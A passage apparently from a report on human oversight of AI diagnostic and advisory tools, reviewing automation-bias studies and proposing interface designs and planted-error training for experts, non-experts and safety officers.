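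Wrong advice was especially harmful when the problem on an X-ray was in a known blind spot, such as the area behind the heart. Domain expertise may therefore help partly because experts know where people tend to miss problems. Radiologists with more years of experience also made more accurate diagnoses.

Gaube and colleagues concluded that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but each person received wrong advice on only two cases, which is too few to show this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would still accept both and 25% would reject both. The actual figures were only slightly higher. A hospital that chose overseers with a two-error test would therefore be choosing them mostly by chance.

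The radiologists rated advice as worse when they believed it came from AI, but this belief did not significantly affect their diagnoses. An expert who expresses doubts about AI may therefore follow its advice as much as anyone else.

### Experience and confidence in diagnosing skin lesions

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, studied 302 people from 41 countries, including dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners. Participants diagnosed pictures of skin lesions, then saw an AI system's output and could change their answers. The most useful output, a list of the system's probabilities for seven possible diagnoses, raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%.

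The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses, and experts changed 14.7%. When the AI disagreed with experts, they switched in about 30% of cases if they were confident and 54% if they were not. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. Experts gained about 13% from the AI's help when they were unsure but nothing when they were confident, because in those cases they were usually already right. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they were confident.

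The researchers then altered the probabilities so that the AI favoured a random wrong diagnosis wherever it had originally been right. Among the 155 participants in this comparison, the median effect of the AI's help changed from a gain of 9.5% to a loss of 6.3%. Every experience group was susceptible, including experts. Only 14 participants had more than ten years' experience, so the estimate for that group is imprecise.

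Random errors may also be easier to notice than those a real AI system makes. Calling a mole a vascular lesion may look absurd to a dermatologist, but a real system is more likely to confuse conditions that look alike. These results could therefore overstate how well experts would resist real errors.

### Tutors who were no better at the task

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of tutoring, reported almost the reverse of the chest X-ray results. The participants were 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel. Both groups completed a short training module on effective praise, then judged whether a tutor's comments to a student met the module's criteria. GPT-4 supplied advice that was right 80% of the time.

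On average across the four display versions with AI advice, the tutors were right on 30% of the items where the advice was wrong, compared with 20% for the non-tutors. But the tutors also rejected 18% of correct advice, compared with 11% for the non-tutors. Because the AI was usually right, the non-tutors were more accurate overall.

The table compares these results with those for chest X-rays. The hit and false-alarm rates are group averages, so d′ and the criterion, c, are rough estimates.

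| Group | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (chest X-rays) | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Other doctors (chest X-rays) | 38% | 25% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tutors (praise) | 30% | 18% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Non-tutors (praise) | 20% | 11% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The radiologists were much better than the other doctors at telling right advice from wrong, but were about equally ready to object. The tutors objected more readily than the non-tutors but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

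A likely reason is that the tutors' training gave them no advantage on this task. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of the comments correctly, compared with 71.4% for the non-tutors. On the comments that GPT-4 got wrong, both groups were right only about half the time without AI, about the same as guessing, so neither had much basis for correcting the model's errors.

A job title is therefore weak evidence that someone can catch an AI system's errors. A deployer would learn more by measuring how well a prospective overseer does the task without AI, particularly on the cases the system gets wrong.

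### Where the common view fails

The evidence supports the claim that non-experts over-rely on AI. In the mammogram, brain-scan, chest X-ray and tutoring studies, people with less experience or training followed wrong advice more often. But experts over-relied too. Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong chest X-ray diagnoses, and very experienced mammogram readers made far more mistakes when the suggestion was wrong.

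The evidence that experts rely too little on advice is much weaker. The tutors fit this pattern, but the radiologists in the 2021 chest X-ray experiment rejected correct advice far less often than doctors with less training. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists also did slightly better than the others when the suggestion was right.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) offers some support for the common view that expertise helps. Misleading AI advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts doing an art task, and from 51% to 44% among professionals doing a dermatology task. When the professionals started with the right answer, they kept it despite misleading advice 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when they started with a wrong answer, they switched to correct advice only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for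 the non-experts. Because the two groups did different tasks, we can't conclude that expertise caused these differences.

In the same study, non-experts who did better against misleading advice tended to be less accurate when the AI was right. This suggests that some of them objected more readily to the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, as the tutors did.

Experts often gain less from AI than other people, but this alone doesn't prove that they neglect good advice. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review, summarises research in which AI raised the share of skin cancers that generalists detected from 64.6% to 92.5%. Expert dermatologists improved only from 84.2% to 86.3%, but they had less room to improve. AI increased false alarms only among the generalists.

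A 2026 review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, concludes that expert clinicians may benefit less from AI assistance than non-experts, though some results were mixed. Evidence of under-reliance has to come from cases where the expert was wrong, the AI was right and the expert still kept her answer.

### AI expertise and different kinds of explanation

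These studies provide much less evidence about AI expertise. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, doctors reported how much they knew about AI, but neither this nor any other measured characteristic significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. In a follow-up with 223 doctors, those who claimed more knowledge of AI made more accurate diagnoses (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). But all the advice in that study was correct, so the doctors who agreed with it most often scored highest, and the study did not test who would catch an error.

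Self-rating is also a crude measure of AI expertise. Such expertise may well help people more in detecting drift than in catching single wrong outputs, but none of these experiments tested drift.

The follow-up also tested whether arrows on the X-rays, which pointed to the area behind the diagnosis, helped one group more than the other. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7% among non-radiologists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.4% among radiologists, which could be due to chance. The two gains are similar and the radiologists were already close to the maximum score, so these results don't establish that the arrows helped non-radiologists more. The arrows may also have just made the advice more persuasive.

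The tutoring study did include wrong advice. When shown only the AI's answer, tutors followed 66% of the wrong advice and non-tutors followed 76%. When the AI also highlighted phrases, the rates were 65% and 79%. When it gave written reasons instead of highlights, the rates were 75% and 80%, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Fluent reasons may have made the tutors less sceptical, but the study did not directly test whether reasons affected the two groups differently.

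### Feeling like an expert

People can also behave like experts because they believe they are. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that this belief is the main reason people discount advice. Someone who feels capable sees less need to defer to an outside source, whether or not their confidence is justified.

Earlier research found that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than members of the public did, and became less accurate as a result. In another study, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Novices were more susceptible to wrong advice. This supports the common view more directly than the chest X-ray experiment does, and suggests that radiologists' behaviour varies with the task and how they receive advice.

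However, confidence is sometimes justified. The skin experts were usually right when they were confident, and both groups of doctors in the 2021 chest X-ray experiment were more confident in correct diagnoses than in wrong ones. Doctors who followed wrong advice often had some doubt about it. An overseer's confidence can therefore be a useful sign of whether she is right, if someone has checked how closely it matches her accuracy.

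### When the AI gives no advice

An AI system abstains when it withholds an answer, for example because it is too uncertain. Abstaining could improve the answers it does give, but people may respond differently to those answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise them only when it judged its input useful. It gave them no advice on two of the eight decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

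| Perceived financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated group, about a quarter of participants | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance among people who considered themselves experts. Acceptance fell slightly among everyone else, and although that fall was not statistically significant, the difference between the two groups' responses was. Participants' accuracy on their first choices did not explain this difference, which suggests their belief in their own expertise mattered more than their ability.

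Some of the self-rated experts' low acceptance was harmless, because each decision had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended the one they hadn't chosen. A clearer comparison includes only self-rated experts who had started with a poor choice. Before any abstention, they accepted the AI's advice at similar rates in both groups, 57% and 61%. Later, acceptance fell to 41% among those who always received advice and rose to 67% among those who had experienced abstention. The AI never gave wrong advice, so bad advice can't explain the decline. This analysis uses only 182 responses.

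The researchers think this happens because experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own judgement, and abstention gives them some relief. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. However, the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the experts' higher acceptance, which leaves much of the effect unexplained.

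Since the AI was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors. Abstention might make errors harder to catch, because an overseer who accepts more of the remaining outputs will also accept more of the errors among them.

The head-scan tool illustrates the trade-off. In the earlier calibration example, its 50 least confident readings contained 16 of its 50 errors, so 34 errors would remain if it abstained on those scans. The overseer originally caught 60% of the errors and missed 20. With abstention, she would miss fewer than 20 if she caught at least 15 of the remaining 34, or about 44%. She could therefore become somewhat less careful and patients would still benefit. But she would have to read the 50 withheld scans herself, and any mistakes she made on them would reduce the benefit.

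### Artificial errors and the lack of appointed overseers

The experiments included far more errors than a good AI system would make. Wrong advice made up 30% of the main mammogram set, 25% of the chest X-ray cases and 20% of the tutoring items. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the reported hit rates could overstate how often both experts and novices would catch the mistakes of a tool with a 5% error rate.

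Other features of the experiments may have had the opposite effect. The mammogram and tutoring studies both began with a run of correct advice, ten cases in one and five in the other, so participants briefly saw a system that seemed perfect but had no chance to learn its typical errors. A radiologist who has used the same tool for a year might recognise many of its mistakes immediately. None of these studies compared people with more and less experience of the system, so they can't show how much that experience would help.

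*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. The chest X-ray advice was simulated too. Simulation makes the results depend less on the quality of the AI models of the time, but they still come from a single short session in which no diagnosis affected a patient.

None of these studies tested people an organisation had appointed as overseers. As in most research on explanations, the participants' job was to give the right answer, not to find faults in the system.

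## How should interfaces differ for expert and non-expert overseers?

Designers should build an interface around the checks its overseer is able to make. Take a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A neuroradiologist, who specialises in brain images, can look at a scan and judge whether the tool is right. An emergency doctor often can't do that for a small bleed, but she may notice that a patient is getting worse although the tool has found nothing. A clinical safety officer, who watches for risks to patients across many cases, may be unable to read a scan but still notice that errors have doubled on one machine.

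| Overseer | What she can check | What she needs to see | What helps her little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Whether the output fits the evidence | The full scan, and a chance to judge it before the output appears | Long explanations of things she knows |
| Person without the domain expertise | Whether the case is within the tool's stated limits, and whether the output fits other facts she knows | Explicit limits of use, plain warnings, a few simple checks and a quick route to someone who can decide | Heatmaps and measurements she can't interpret |
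| Technical overseer | Whether results have changed, and for whom | Trends, comparisons between groups and machines, and logs | One scan at a time |

The rows describe kinds of knowledge, and one person may have several. A neuroradiologist in her first week with a tool lacks system experience, so she needs its list of known errors as much as anyone. The rules in the table are inferences from what each person can check. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers to consider what deployers know, but it doesn't contain rules like these.

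Non-experts often ask for fuller explanations than experts do. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), expert workers wanted short signals that would quickly support or challenge their own judgement, while less experienced workers wanted longer reasons they could learn from. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) also suggested more detail for less experienced doctors. These are only preferences, and neither study shows that the extra detail helps anyone catch an error. Fluent reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, so the extra detail for non-experts should cover the tool's limits and how to check its output, rather than arguments for the output.

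### Guidance that helps beginners and hinders experts

The best evidence for giving experts less guidance comes from research on teaching. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews experiments in which the same guidance helped beginners and hindered more knowledgeable learners. The usual explanation is that people can keep only a little new information in mind at once. Guidance saves beginners a long search for what matters, but experts already know what matters and use up attention matching the guidance to their own knowledge.

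The original 1998 study, *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design*, tested this with electrical wiring diagrams. Some trainees studied diagrams with embedded explanatory text, and others studied the diagrams alone. The researchers tested them as beginners and again after intensive training. On a fault-finding test, the text raised beginners' scores by 1.89 standard deviations but lowered scores by 0.88 after training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee with the text did better than about 97% of those without it before training, but only about 19% afterward.

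Other experiments in Kalyuga's review found similar reversals. The figures are again in standard deviations.

| Guidance | Effect on less knowledgeable people | Effect on more knowledgeable people |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedded in a wiring diagram | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Icons added to a simulation of gases, such as a burner for temperature | +1.60 | −1.39 |
| Word definitions within a text instead of in a glossary | +1.08 | −0.79 |
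| Linked pages with restricted navigation instead of free navigation | +0.53 | −0.13 |

The "experts" in the wiring study had trained for weeks, so they were more like doctors who have got used to a tool than specialists with twenty years' practice. Most of the experiments measured learning, and the guidance was always correct. Experts also don't always do better with less help. When the gas simulation became more complex, with three quantities to follow instead of two, the icons helped both groups. A neuroradiologist may therefore welcome guidance on a confusing scan taken after surgery, even if the same guidance would slow her down on an ordinary one.

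*Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) describes an experiment closer to clinical work, though it involved no AI errors. People guided a needle into an artificial model of a prostate using augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to what they see. A cue showing the needle's trajectory made novices more accurate. A separate window helped experts finish about 12% faster and pull the needle back about half as often, possibly because they used it to check alignment quickly. No cue improved every measure for both groups.

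### Detail on demand

An interface can serve both groups by showing a short version and letting people open the rest. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposes this based on two user studies. Explanations appear only when the user asks for them, and a user who keeps asking eventually gets a tool for trying different inputs.

In a study by Mor Vered and colleagues, published in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018), participants monitored a software agent whose reasoning had three layers: the facts it had taken in, its inferences from them, and its predictions, with their uncertainty. Some participants had to go through this information in a fixed order, while others chose which parts to see. Those who chose performed as well as the others, had a lower workload and trusted the agent more.

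The lower workload is useful if an overseer spends the time she saves on checking. The extra trust is less clearly a benefit, because performance did not improve. Vered and colleagues also note that the fixed order has the advantage of ensuring that everyone sees particular information that could affect the decision.

More recent work suggests that this advantage matters. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants failed an attention test placed inside the explanations, probably because people don't read an explanation closely when the task seems easy and the AI confirms what they already thought. A missed bleed creates the same situation. The emergency doctor sees nothing on the scan and the tool marks nothing, so she has no reason to open the panel where she would learn that the tool may miss small bleeds on this scanner.

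Designers can safely put background behind a click, such as how the tool was trained or a longer list of similar cases, but any limit that applies to the scan on screen must be visible from the start. The navigation result in Kalyuga's table also suggests giving non-experts a short, fixed set of checks instead of a menu to explore.

### Displays that make a fault visible

In ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for industrial plants, a display should show the relationships that hold when a system works properly, so that operators can see when a fault breaks one of them. For example, if more water flows into a tank than out, the level should rise. An operator who sees both flows and the level together can spot a leak without calculating anything.

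Vicente and colleagues tested the approach in the 1990s on DURESS, a simulated plant that heats water in two tanks. Some participants saw the settings of the pumps, valves and heaters along with the target readings. Others also saw how water and energy balanced across the plant, and they were generally better at diagnosing faults. The drawn routes in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues worked on a similar principle, although that experiment wasn't designed to test the approach.

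A diagnostic display can show some relationships that ought to hold, though it can't expose every wrong reading, because diagnosis has no equivalent of the law that water can't vanish. The number of image slices the tool analysed should equal the number the scanner sent, and an emergency doctor can check this without being able to read the scan. A patient whose scan the tool left unmarked shouldn't need surgery for a bleed the same night. Two scanners that receive similar patients should have similar shares of marked scans, and a safety officer could see on a chart if the shares diverged.

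### What twelve graders wanted

A clear display helps only if the overseer is willing to keep looking at it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, the 2025 co-design study, asked people who knew a task well how an interface could help them oversee it and stay motivated. Cedric Faas and colleagues held four workshops with three people each, two with computer science students and two with psychology researchers. All the participants had graded before, but hardly any had used AI for it.

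Each workshop had two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants oversaw an AI system that had graded 82 answers to test questions. They had 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had done and what they needed. In the second, each group built a paper model of its ideal interface.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. Afterwards they preferred to focus on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students who had narrowly failed. They wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people or with the AI.

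Faas and colleagues interpreted these needs using SMART, a theory of work design that describes five characteristics of good work. They derived twelve points for designers to consider, grouped by these characteristics.

| Characteristic | What the interface should support | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills; meaningful work | A separate area for odd or borderline answers |
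| Mastery | Understanding the AI and one's role; feedback | Average confidence for each exercise; the effect of each correction on results |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing and method | Sorting answers, or saving them for later |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues, the people affected and the AI | A "Board of Shame" for funny answers; comments to students |
| Tolerable | Manageable demands; no conflict between roles | Small goals with progress bars; reminders to take breaks |

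The cases that keep people interested aren't always the ones the AI gets wrong. One participant felt bad about taking marks away from students, while another was happier looking for students the AI had graded too harshly. An interface built around those feelings would catch grades that were too low and miss ones that were too high. Starting with the AI's least confident grades, as one participant proposed, would leave the errors it was confident about until last. Some groups wanted a chatty AI colleague, which the study warns might increase bias.

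Two groups removed the button for accepting each grade because it tempted them to regrade everything. Removing it suits a person who reviews only a sample. A neuroradiologist should keep the button because she has to reach a decision on every scan and the hospital needs a record of each decision.

The study's most useful finding is that domain experts tend to go back to doing the task themselves unless the interface makes clear what oversight requires of them. The study did not measure how many errors anyone caught, compare experts with novices, or test the finished designs.

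### A new scanner and missed small bleeds

In an example with invented numbers, the hospital installs scanner B, which takes 300 of its 1,000 head scans a month. Of those 300 patients, 45 have a bleed. On the old scanner's images, the tool would have missed three of those bleeds and wrongly marked 12 healthy scans. On scanner B's images, it misses nine bleeds, and the six additional missed bleeds are all small. They raise the tool's errors across the hospital from 50 a month to 56.

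| Element | Neuroradiologist | Emergency doctor at night | Clinical safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Full images, before anything else | Images, next to the tool's status | Only through a link from a reported case |
| Tool's output | Appears after she records her own finding | Appears at once, worded "no bleed marked" and never "clear" | Totals for each scanner |
| New-scanner notice | "Scanner B: tool not yet checked on this machine" | The same words, plus "Do not use this result to rule out a bleed" | The same words, with the date of the first scan and the number since |
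| Confidence score | Hidden for scanner B until someone has checked its calibration | Hidden, for the same reason | A calibration chart for each scanner |
| Known errors | A short list, one click away | Any that apply to this patient, in plain words | The full list, with dates and software versions |
| Checks | Does my finding match the tool's? | Right patient? All slices analysed? Do the symptoms fit? | Have missed bleeds risen on one scanner, or since an update? |
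| Action | Correct the result and report it in one step | Send the scan to the on-call radiologist | Open a review and ask for the tool's suspension |

The neuroradiologist can catch an individual missed bleed if it is visible. She records her finding before seeing the tool's result, so a missing flag can't influence her. When she marks a bleed that the tool hasn't, the software logs the disagreement. However, she is unlikely to notice that the tool is missing more bleeds than it used to. If four neuroradiologists share the work, each will see about two of the nine missed bleeds a month, compared with fewer than one before.

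Judging first may also have a drawback. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. The neuroradiologist might therefore keep a wrong reading when the tool is right.

The emergency doctor probably can't see a bleed a few millimetres wide on the scan. Suppose her patient has fallen, takes blood thinners and is drowsier than an hour ago. The notice shows her that the tool's result doesn't establish whether there is a bleed, and the patient's condition is a further reason to send the scan to the on-call radiologist. Her screen should show the radiologist's name, when to expect an answer and a second number to call if nobody responds.

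Since the notice applies to every scan from the new machine, she would refer all of them. If a third of the 300 scans take place at night, that means about three referrals a night, which one on-call radiologist could probably handle. A hospital with ten times as many scans would need another plan, such as using the old scanner for emergencies.

Of the three, only the safety officer can see the pattern, and only if the software divides the errors in the right way. The table below uses the three-standard-deviation limit described earlier.

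| Monthly chart | Usual errors | Errors with the fault | Errors needed for a signal | Chance of a signal in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, whole hospital | 50 | 56 | 71 | About 3% |
| All errors, scanner B | 15 | 21 | 27 | About 11% |
| Missed bleeds, scanner B | 3 | 9 | 9 | About 56% |

Even the best chart gives no signal in almost half of months, and it relies on confirmed errors that may arrive weeks late. The share of scanner B's scans that the tool marks would fall only from 18% to 16%, too small a change to stand out in a month. The notice about the new scanner is therefore the most valuable early sign, because software can issue it with the first scan.

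Staff reports can also reveal a fault before the charts do. The software could alert the safety officer when staff report three missed bleeds from one scanner in a week. If staff caught and reported every miss, the alert would go off in about one week out of three with the fault and one week out of 30 without it.

### How a concern passes between them

When the neuroradiologist corrects the tool, the interface should create a report that lists the scanner, the software version, the tool's output and her finding. When the emergency doctor makes a referral, it should create a similar report, to which the on-call radiologist adds her finding. Both reports go to the safety officer without anyone retyping them.

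The safety officer can't judge whether a disputed spot is blood, so she asks a senior radiologist, who doesn't see the tool's output, to reread scans from the new machine that the tool left unmarked. There are about 250 of these a month, which is roughly a day's work at two minutes each. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a similar process, a clinical lead then suspends the tool for the affected uses, informs the hospital's digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor.

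All three screens should change as soon as the suspension takes effect. The emergency doctor's screen should say "Tool switched off for scanner B", because she might take the absence of marks as good news. The people who raised the concern should also hear what happened, because a doctor who reports two missed bleeds and hears nothing may not report the third. Gaube and colleagues list "normalisation of deviance" among the risks, meaning that staff get used to a fault and stop treating it as one.

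This chain can break if the night-time radiologist works for another company, because she might correct the result in her own software and leave no record in the hospital's. The hospital should arrange for her to send the same report.

### Which parts of the design have been tested

Researchers have tested some of these features separately, mostly on other tasks. No experiment seems to have tested the whole arrangement with appointed overseers.

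| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Let experts judge before they see the output | Partly tested: people corrected a model's large mistakes better in the apartment-price experiment; it adds work |
| Describe the tool's known errors | Tested on three kinds of task, where it improved error detection |
| Point out that a case is unusual | Tested with the public on apartment prices, where it improved estimates |
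| Give experts less guidance | Tested in teaching; inferred for oversight |
| Let people open further detail | Tested with a software agent: less work, same performance |
| Give non-experts simple checks and a route to a specialist | Inferred |
| Divide error charts by scanner and type of error | Supported by calculation; not tested with people reading the charts |
| Show the same warnings to everyone | Inferred |

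### Separate, layered or adaptive interfaces

A provider could build a separate interface for each role. Each one would be simple, and the provider could test it with the people who will use it. But colleagues would see different information. The emergency doctor might ask the neuroradiologist about "the yellow warning" when the neuroradiologist's screen has none. Separate interfaces also cost more to maintain, and the provider could update one and miss another.

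Separate interfaces for experts and non-experts depend on classifying people correctly. A trainee radiologist covering the night shift may get the expert interface, which lacks the plain warnings she needs. Job titles are a weak guide to who can catch an AI system's errors, so such mistakes could be common.

The top layer of a layered interface is the same for everyone and shows the tool's status, its output and any warning that applies to the case. Lower layers hold the specialist material. The user's role decides which layer opens first, but anyone can open the others. The main weakness is that people may never look below the top layer, so it has to contain everything they must not miss and still be short enough to read.

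An adaptive interface changes by itself. The proceedings edited by Madumal and colleagues describe one in AIM, a military system that helps one operator supervise more than a dozen uncrewed vehicles. When something changes, AIM explains what happened and why, adjusting the amount of detail to a model of the operator's knowledge, past use of the system and current workload. The paper describes how this works but doesn't test whether it helps operators notice more faults.

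There is a good argument for interfaces that adapt to the user's expertise, because the trainees in the wiring study outgrew their guidance within weeks and a fixed interface would not have kept up. But expertise is hard to measure. Kalyuga gives the lack of suitable real-time tests as one reason tailored teaching remained rare. Software that infers expertise from behaviour instead can easily misjudge it. A radiologist who accepts 40 outputs in a row without opening any detail may know the tool very well, or she may have stopped checking. If she has stopped checking and the software classes her as an expert, it will remove guidance when she needs more of it.

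When software can't determine whether an overseer is an expert, it should show more guidance. Extra guidance slows an expert down and may make her somewhat less accurate, but omitting it can hide the only sign of malfunction that a non-expert can understand.

The layered interface seems the best choice for the head-scan tool. It could adapt slightly to each user, for example by collapsing explanations she has read many times, as long as she can see that this has happened and undo it. Warnings should stay in the same place for every user. Before relying on the shared layer, a hospital could test it by having an emergency doctor and a neuroradiologist discuss a case over the phone, each looking at her own screen, and noting where they misunderstand each other.

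## How can overseers be trained and tested on detecting malfunction?

An interface can warn overseers that a tool makes mistakes, but people who have only been warned tend to check less carefully than people who have seen the tool fail. Trainers can provide that experience safely by planting known errors. Because the errors are known, a hospital can also measure how many its overseers catch.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing one

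The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin studied this difference with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but had to click to open each one.

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people worked with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced careless checking but did not eliminate it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

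The benefit also seems limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey note that training with wrong diagnoses had not made people check more when the aid reported no fault. They therefore tested the reverse with 23 engineering students. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, about half also experienced two faults that the aid did not report. In the test, the aid failed to report two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

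| Mistake in the test | Only heard that the aid could fail | Also experienced unreported faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were small, but the first row shows a very large difference between them. The difference disappeared by the second unreported fault, probably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first. In a hospital, radiologists could end up learning that lesson by missing a patient's bleed. The last row shows that practice with unreported faults did not protect people from wrong diagnoses. Training for the head-scan tool should therefore include missed bleeds, false marks and scans that never reached the server, because practice with false marks alone may leave radiologists just as likely to overlook an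 unmarked bleed.

In a study of 88 engineering students, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested how long the benefit of experiencing an early failure lasts. A diagnostic aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the students who had experienced the early failure, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

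Most of that difference came from the shorter sessions. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 people who had experienced an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 who hadn't. After twenty correct diagnoses, two people who had experienced an early failure followed the wrong one, compared with three who hadn't. These numbers are too small to show that the protection fades, and people who had experienced the early failure kept checking slightly more of the necessary readings throughout. But even the long sessions lasted only two hours, so a hospital can't assume that one planted error in an induction course will still help a year later.

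The experiment also showed that people can open the evidence without taking it in. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. A test of overseers should therefore measure how many errors they catch, because a log showing that a radiologist opened all the images doesn't prove that she looked at them attentively.

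Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which experiencing failures made mistakes less common, but some trained people still made them. Training is worthwhile, but a provider can't rely on it to make up for a display that hides signs of an error.

### How planted errors work

Airports have the most established system of planted errors. Real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that a screener may never see one, and people often overlook rare targets. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes how a European airport does this. The last column of the table adapts these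 steps to the head-scan tool.

| Step | Airport baggage | Head-scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Choose realistic errors | A library of about 1,000 images of bombs, guns, knives and other items, with at least 10% replaced each year | Past scans on which the tool made a confirmed error, including bleeds it missed |
| Insert them | Software projects an item onto about 3% of bag images | Software adds these past scans to the worklist, along with past scans that the tool read correctly |
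| Reveal them before harm | When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional, and she inspects the bag again without it | The software identifies a planted scan as soon as the radiologist signs it, and blocks the report from any patient's record |
| Give feedback | The software records a hit or a miss, and a low score leads to extra training | She sees the right answer and the sign that could have revealed the error |

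The airport needs the second inspection because the bag is real and could contain a real weapon as well as the fictional one. The hospital needs a stricter safeguard because a patient could get the wrong treatment if a radiologist accepts a planted wrong reading of their current scan, whereas missing a fictional gun doesn't put a gun on the plane. The hospital should therefore plant whole past cases and leave the readings of current patients' scans unchanged.

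Some airports do something similar with checked baggage. Their software shows screeners complete pre-recorded images of bags between the images of real ones. Staff can inspect these images beforehand and remove any that are unrealistic, too easy or too hard. They can also include harmless bags to measure false alarms as well as hits. The hospital needs to include past scans that the tool read correctly for the same reason. Otherwise, a radiologist who rejected every planted scan would get a perfect score.

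Buser and colleagues compared airport screeners' scores on planted threats with their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. The data covered nearly 1,200 covert tests and 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' scores on planted threats predicted their performance in the covert tests. An earlier comparison by other researchers had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another, so the new result strengthens a case that was previously weak. It supports using planted errors to measure detection, but it doesn't show that planting them makes screeners better at finding real threats.

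### How many planted errors it takes to judge one person

A single overseer's score depends partly on luck, because some planted errors are harder than others. Buser and colleagues measured this using reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of the threats on average.

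A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication. If a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data, gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test. If a test with 100 planted errors has a reliability of 0.7, it would need about 170 to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

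Most radiologists, unlike airport screeners, see too few cases for planted errors to measure individual performance reliably. Suppose a radiologist reads 250 head scans a month and the hospital adds five with planted errors. If the airport figures applied to her, she would need 20 months to reach 100 planted errors and more than six years to reach 390. By then the tool would probably have changed several times. The hospital can pool its radiologists' results to judge the training or the display, but it shouldn't use a few months of planted errors to rank individuals.

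The difficulty of test items matters as well as their number. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a 2005 study, found that screeners' scores were reliable for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage, possibly because screeners caught so many of the threats in cabin bags that their scores hardly differed. It recommended combining results over time and using a large library of items that represent the threats screeners have to find.

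### The forced-error mode in the Spanish guide

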